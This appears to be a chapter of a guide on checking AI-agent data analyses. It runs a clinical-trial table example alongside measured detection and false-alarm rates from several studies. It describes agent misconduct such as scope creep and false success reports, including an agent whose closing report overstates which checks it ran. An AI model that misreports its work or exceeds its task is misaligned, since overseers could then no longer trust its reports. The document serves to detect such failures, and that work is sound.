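A reviewer who opens the finished table first can judge little except whether it looks reasonable, and Panko found no evidence for this kind of eyeballing. It's better to start with the question and the steps that produced the table. Panko recommends software inspections as a model. In *Thinking is Bad* (2008), he describes how the code's author begins an inspection by explaining the requirements and how the work flows. He also advises stopping after about two hours or 200 lines of code, because people find fewer errors when they go faster.

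For the blood-pressure table, the material could fit on a page:

```
question:   mean change per assigned arm, visit 3 minus visit 1, in mmHg;
            exclude withdrawn patients
data flow:  visits.csv    1,200 rows -> 400 changes
            patients.csv    408 rows -> 400 without duplicates
                                     -> 380 without withdrawals
evidence:   final script, original output of each check,
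            three patients calculated by hand
unsettled:  whether the duplicate entries agree on the treatment arm
separate:   results/table2.csv and the agent's closing report
```

The reviewer needs to take the question from the analyst's request or the trial protocol. A reviewer who relies on the agent's summary will check the work against the agent's own reading of the question. Song found no clear benefit from giving model reviewers the request, but human reviewers need it, because a script that keeps withdrawn patients looks sound to anyone who doesn't know those patients should be excluded.

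The evidence given to a reviewer should include the data as well as the code. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and Althoff (2023) watched 22 analysts check AI-written analyses using explanations, code, charts and tables they could explore. Analysts comfortable with code read it, while others relied on the explanations or went back to the original data when they couldn't tell where a result had come from. The study didn't measure how many errors they caught, but it suggests that a reviewer who can't read Python will need the intermediate tables.

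Reviewers should read the agent's explanations late in the review, if at all. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), a researcher checked a model's labels for passages of text. The researcher was supposed to judge each label only from the passage and the definition, and to use the model's reasoning only to find the relevant words and classify mistakes. The researchers still saw a risk that reading the reasoning had biased the judgements towards the model's view. Someone reviewing the blood-pressure analysis can lower that risk by writing down, before opening table2.csv, how many patients should be in each arm and which patients would be easiest to get wrong.

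## Measuring the checks and combining them

Writing down the expected number of patients helps only if a wrong table would fail the comparison. An analyst can test this with a seeded error, which is an error planted to see whether a check detects it. A check's detection rate is the share of faulty results it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct results it flags.

A check's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) had 12 language models judge a colleague's medical-physics results, half of which contained a planted error. Mistral Large 3 flagged 90% of the wrong results, but also 85% of the correct ones.

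### Planting errors

A good test of a check uses pairs of records that differ only in the planted error. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) removes a successful tool call and its result from one of two copies of a record, to imitate a step that never ran. *CatchBench* (2026) plants one fault in each of 188 real coding-agent runs, for instance by making a step rely on an outdated reading of a file, and keeps the clean run for comparison.

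The analyst can do the same with copies of the blood-pressure data, script and trace:

| Class | Planted error | Correct version that should pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong output | Enter another patient twice in patients.csv | Two different patients with identical readings |
| Wrong location | Make the script read last month's visits.csv | The current visits.csv, copied to another folder |
| Silent non-execution | Look for "yes" in the column of "Y" | A trial in which nobody withdrew |
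| Scope creep | Add a line that drops large falls in blood pressure | A script with only the requested rounding added |
| False success report | Delete a calculation from the trace but keep the claim that it ran | The same claim with the calculation still in the trace |

The correct versions should include unusual data, because it is the most likely to cause false alarms. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026), for example, includes batches of crystal structures that look faulty but aren't, such as structures that genuinely contain no hydrogen.

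Each check should also be run on an empty file. *Bounded Loops* (2026) calls a check vacuous if it passes when the thing it should examine is missing. For example, a check that a ledger balances will pass on an empty ledger because both totals are zero. It reports 47 vacuous checks in a shipped catalogue and 14 more in its own tests. The uniqueness check for the blood-pressure data would also pass on an empty patients.csv, which has no repeated patients, so a second check should confirm that the file has 400 distinct patients. A planted error also exposed Wu's 67 empty checks.

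People who test a check they wrote themselves tend to plant the errors they designed it to catch. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) evaluates a checker that looks for information lost when software translates a conversation between AI services. Agents that couldn't see the checker wrote the test cases from product specifications. The checker detected 95 of 125 faults (76%) and wrongly flagged 2 of 100 allowed changes. It also detected 37 of 40 faults in a separate set that people designed.

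A check's score also depends on the size of the errors used to test it. In Nusrat's test, 85% of the planted errors changed the final result by at least 5%. A crude rule that flagged results outside the usual range, without doing any calculation, caught 37% of them. The duplicate patients change one arm's mean by slightly less than 5%, so a high score on large errors is little evidence that a check would catch them.

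Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a rule-based checker found all 553 faults planted in research records, while two model-based judges given the same evidence found 342 and 319. None of the three raised a false alarm, but only 19 records were correct, so the true rate could be as high as about 15%. An analyst who plants one error of each class can learn whether the checks can fail, but can't reliably estimate how often they will.

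### The factory simulations

*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, November 2026) contains the most useful measurement of checks on errors that agents made themselves. In the study, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 built factory simulations from written descriptions. The 18 tasks ranged from a single machine to published production lines, and each simulation had to predict figures such as parts per hour.

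The researchers wrote a reference model for every task. An agent's model was valid if its throughput and machine use were within 5% of the reference, and its queue lengths and waiting times were within 15%. Of 243 attempts, 207 produced a valid model and six ran out of tokens without producing one. The other 30 were silent errors, in which the model ran normally but gave wrong answers.

A build-and-run test, which requires a model to complete a short run without an error or a standstill, caught none of the 30 silent errors. Eight behavioural checks caught 16 of them (53%) but also flagged 21 of the 207 valid models (10%). These checks test whether a model is internally consistent, for instance whether every part that enters is accounted for, or whether an operator is working at a machine that has stopped.

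| Mistake | Models | Flagged by a behavioural check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted an operator's break as working time | 15 | 15 |
| Doubled a demand figure that was already doubled | 9 | 0 |
| Used the wrong time unit | 3 | 1 |
| Added a priority rule nobody had asked for | 2 | 0 |
| Misread how a forklift handles parts | 1 | 0 |

A single check caught all 15 operator errors without a false alarm. A check based on Little's law made the sixteenth catch by coincidence. The law says that the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate times the average time they spend there. It holds only over a long run, and the check's run was short, so the check also flagged valid models with a large queue, which caused most of the false alarms. Leaving this check out would probably have removed most of them and lost only the coincidental catch, which is a reason to measure each check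 separately.

The 53% is an upper bound, because the researchers wrote the checks after seeing how the agents failed. They also planted 45 defects in correct models:

| Check | Planted defects caught |
| --- | --- |
| Build-and-run test | 4 of 45 (9%) |
| Eight behavioural checks | 11 of 45 (24%) |
| Comparison with a reference model | 32 of 45 (71%) |

The build-and-run test caught only missing connections that stopped a line. It missed wrong routes, capacities and units because these errors did not prevent a run. The behavioural checks caught no defect that the other two tests both missed. Even the reference comparison missed 13 defects, probably because many changed the measured figures by less than the permitted margin.

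No behavioural check could detect a misread specification, because a model can be internally consistent and still represent the wrong problem. In one task, the text said that demand had doubled, but the starting model already contained the doubled figure. All nine attempts doubled it again. The wording was ambiguous, so the fault was partly the researchers'. In another task, two agents read minutes as hours and got a throughput 60 times too low. Comparing the result with a plausible range from outside the model would have exposed the error, but the behavioural checks had no such range.

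### What a flag is worth

Leaving out the six attempts without a model, the behavioural checks sorted the rest like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Valid | 21 | 186 | 207 |
| Total | 37 | 200 | 237 |

Of the 237 models, 30 (12.7%) were faulty. Of the 200 that passed the checks, 14 (7%) were faulty, so checking cut the share of faulty models by a little under half. Of the 37 flagged models, 16 (43%) were faulty, so most flags were false alarms.

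That last figure depends on how common errors are. If p is the share of results that are faulty, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The following table keeps the detection and false-alarm rates from the factory study and changes only p.

| Faulty before checking | Flags that are real | Faulty among those that pass |
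| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 12.7% | 43% | 7% |
| 40% | 78% | 26% |

The bottom row is close to the situation in the data-analysis benchmarks that Yan and colleagues used, where 41.8% of DS-STAR's delivered tasks had silent errors. In that situation a flag is usually right, but a pass is only weak evidence that the result is correct. The top row is closer to a well-tested routine report. Nusrat's results show the same problem. If 1% of calculations were wrong and the models saw only a colleague's result, at most 9% of the alarms from the seven weaker models would be real. The estimates for the five strongest models range from 20% to 100%, because when errors are rare, a few more or fewer false alarms greatly change the share that are real.

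False alarms take time to investigate, and acting on them can introduce errors. Three of Nusrat's models, when shown only the result, raised a total of 71 false alarms, each with a wrong "corrected" value. An agent that acted on those alarms would have replaced 71 correct numbers with wrong ones.

A check can also raise false alarms because its rules are out of date. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) tested checks built from ontologies, which are formal descriptions of what a database contains. With the official ontology of UniProt, a protein database, flags on real agents' answers were only marginally more precise than random ones. A correct query can fail such a check if it uses a property missing from the ontology. The paper cites a Google rule that automatic code checks must keep effective false positives below 10% so that developers keep trusting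 them. In the factory study, 57% of the flags were false.

Someone responsible for many tables can look for what the checks missed by examining a random sample by hand. To have confidence C of seeing at least one faulty item, *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) gives the sample size as

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a 99% chance of including at least one faulty item, a spot check needs 21 items if 20% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. At the 7% left after the factory checks, it would need 64. As the automated checks improve, a spot check of the same size becomes less likely to find a remaining fault.

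### Adding a second check

Suppose an analyst has two checks like the factory set, each of which misses 47% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.47 × 0.47, or about 22%. If they miss the same errors, 47% still get through. False alarms also accumulate, so two independent checks that each flag 10% of correct results will together flag about 19%.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) gives real examples of both situations. Ghafouri planted 416 faults in records of agents working with simulated patient files, then used a set of fixed rules and six language models to look for them. The table shows six of the eight fault types, each matched to the closest error class.

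| Planted fault | Closest class | Fixed rules | Majority of six models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used another patient's record | Wrong location | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped a unit | Wrong output | 30% | 100% |
| Ordered the wrong test, drug or referral | Wrong output | 0% | 100% |
| Skipped a required laboratory check | Silent non-execution | 100% | 95% |
| Reported an order that it never sent | False success report | 100% | 90% |
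| Reported a value that contradicts the record | False success report | 70% | 35% |
| All 416 faults | | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the majority of models caught 97% of the faults. If their misses had been independent, about 4% (29% × 13%) would have got through, so the pair did slightly better than that. The rules were strong on skipped steps, while the models caught wrong units and codes that the rules didn't cover. Adding more models helped far less. The best single model had a detection rate 81 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, and combining all six raised that gap only to about 85 points, because the models largely missed the same faults.

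The 97% doesn't measure false alarms from the rules. The correct records in Ghafouri's study had all passed the rules already, so the rules couldn't flag any of them. The study also didn't plant any scope creep.

The kind of evidence reviewers are given matters more than the number of reviewers. When Ghafouri's models were given only the request and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of correct records and couldn't pick out the faulty ones. A reference answer doesn't solve this either, since the benchmark's grader accepted all 38 records with a skipped laboratory check. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents that extract data from technical datasheets. Scoring the output caught none of 50 planted silent failures, while checking the trace caught all 50, with no false alarms in 207 runs. But this check tested only whether the agent had used the right tools, so an agent that used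 them on the wrong document would pass.

A second calculation can share the error it is supposed to find. In one of Nusrat's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 left a distance correction out of all 20 of its own radiation-dose calculations. As a checker, it then accepted all 20 results that lacked the correction and flagged 19 of the 20 that included it.

An independently built version can still be worth having. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira gave an agent the written description of a welding workshop and had it program the simulation three times. The three versions gave 5.11 to 5.14 working days per unit, but a published expert model gave 4.84. The researchers traced the gap to the expert model, which occupied the wrong crane. After they corrected both the model and the description, nine new agent-built versions came within 0.4% of the expert model. The agreement among the first three versions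 didn't prove they were right, but their disagreement with the expert model led the researchers to its error. Each of those three versions took about 14 minutes to build and cost about $2.

### Which check for which class

| Class | Automated check | Human check | Evidence needed | What still gets through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong output | Ranges, uniqueness, known-effect tests, an independent calculation | Compare the population, outcome and method with the protocol; calculate a few patients by hand | Original data, final script, a count or total from outside the run | A reasonable definition that answers a different question |
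| Wrong location | Print full paths; compare file hashes | Open the delivered file outside the agent's session; compare sheet and column names with the request | List of expected files, hashes of the released data | A similar column in the right file; files written outside the folders compared |
| Silent non-execution | Counts before and after each step, marker records, a clean rerun | Tick off the requested steps against the step record | Complete trace, expected counts | Missing readings, if the script counts only rows |
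| Scope creep | Compare files, patient numbers and cell values before and after | Read every changed line against the plan | Earlier versions, a plan written in advance | Choices the plan left open; analyses the agent tried and discarded |
| False success report | Search the trace for each claimed action and figure | Open the evidence behind claims that affect the decision | Complete trace, hash of the final table | Claims the trace can't settle; problems the report leaves out |

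Most entries in the last column require a person to know what the request meant or what the agent should have mentioned. Similarly, RADAR's checks removed most errors in combining data but few errors in choosing which data to use.

### How much checking is enough

A check is worth running if the loss it prevents is larger than what it costs. Let L be the loss from a missed error, c the cost of running the check, q the share of results it flags and a the cost of looking into a flag. With p and d as before, the condition is

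p × d × L > c + q × a

Suppose automated checks take two minutes to run and each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, longer than the median for a disputed claim in Yang and colleagues' study. With the factory rates, the checks catch an error in 6.8% of results and flag 15.6%. Checking a result therefore takes an average of 2 + 0.156 × 10, or about 3.6 minutes, so the checks save time on average if a missed error would add more than about 53 minutes of work.

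Human review has a much higher threshold. Suppose it takes two hours and catches 63% of errors, as in Panko's spreadsheet experiment, and that 7% of results are still faulty when it starts. Ignoring false alarms, review is worthwhile only if a missed error would do harm equivalent to more than 120 / (0.07 × 0.63) minutes of work, or about 45 hours. An error in a chart for a team meeting seldom does that much harm, but one in a published trial easily could.

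These numbers are illustrative, but the order they suggest is fairly robust. Every analysis should include the checks that take little effort and run inside the script. Checks on location and execution should come before checks on the numbers, because recalculating the means in an outdated table wastes time. The closing report comes last because its claims must apply to the final version.

| Stage | Low stakes: a table for a team meeting | High stakes: a table for the published trial |
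| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the run | State the definition, output path and expected count | Write and date a full plan; record hashes; make the data read-only; test the checks with seeded errors |
| Location and execution | Check the file's path and time, and the count at each step | Also compare all project files and rerun from a clean folder |
| Extra changes | Look for lines that filter or alter data | Read the whole script against the plan; compare patient numbers |
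| Result | Range and uniqueness checks; one patient by hand | Also known-effect tests, an independent calculation and a human reviewer |
| Closing report | Look up the main claim | Look up every claim that affects the decision |

After any repair, the analyst goes back to the location and execution stage. Restricted permissions are an exception to dividing the checks by stakes. Even a trivial request needs restricted permissions if the agent could delete irreplaceable data, because a later check can't restore it.

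### The blood-pressure table from request to acceptance

Suppose the table is for the published trial. The analyst starts from the plan written to prevent scope creep and adds the expected count of 380, the full output path and a note that patients are grouped by assigned treatment. The analyst then records the hashes of both data files and gives the agent an account that can't change the files.

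The analyst tests the checks on a copy of the data before the run. A filter for "yes" leaves 400 patients, and the script correctly stops. The uniqueness check stops the script when a patient appears twice, and the check for 400 distinct patients rejects an empty patients.csv.

The agent then runs its first script on the real data. The uniqueness check stops the script at the join and lists eight repeated patients. For seven of the eight, the two entries agree. The eighth patient appears in both arms, and no program can determine from the file which arm is correct. The data manager looks up the original treatment assignment, and the analyst adds the answer to the plan.

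In the second run, the step record shows 408 rows, then 400, then 380, and all 380 patients have a usable change. The new table is at the agreed path. The hashes show that only the script and the table have changed, and the script's only filter is the one for withdrawn patients. A rerun in a clean folder gives the same means, −10.0 for arm A and −8.0 for arm B.

For the independent calculation, a different model writes a new script from the trial protocol and takes the list of eligible patients from the enrolment log. The script produces the same means, but the model's output includes an objection that the table should report percentage changes. The analyst checks the protocol, which specifies mmHg, and dismisses the objection without passing it to the agent.

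A colleague now reviews the analysis, starting from the protocol. Before opening the table, she writes down that each arm should have 190 patients. She calculates the changes for three patients by hand, including the one who had appeared in both arms, and finds no discrepancy.

In its closing report, the agent says that all readings passed the range check. The trace shows that the agent ran this check, but on the first version of the script. The analyst reruns the check on the final version, and all readings pass. The report's other important claims match the trace.

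The analyst accepts the table and records its hash, the checks run on it, and that nobody checked whether the clinics had entered the readings correctly. If someone later changes table2.csv, its hash will no longer match the recorded one and the acceptance will no longer apply.
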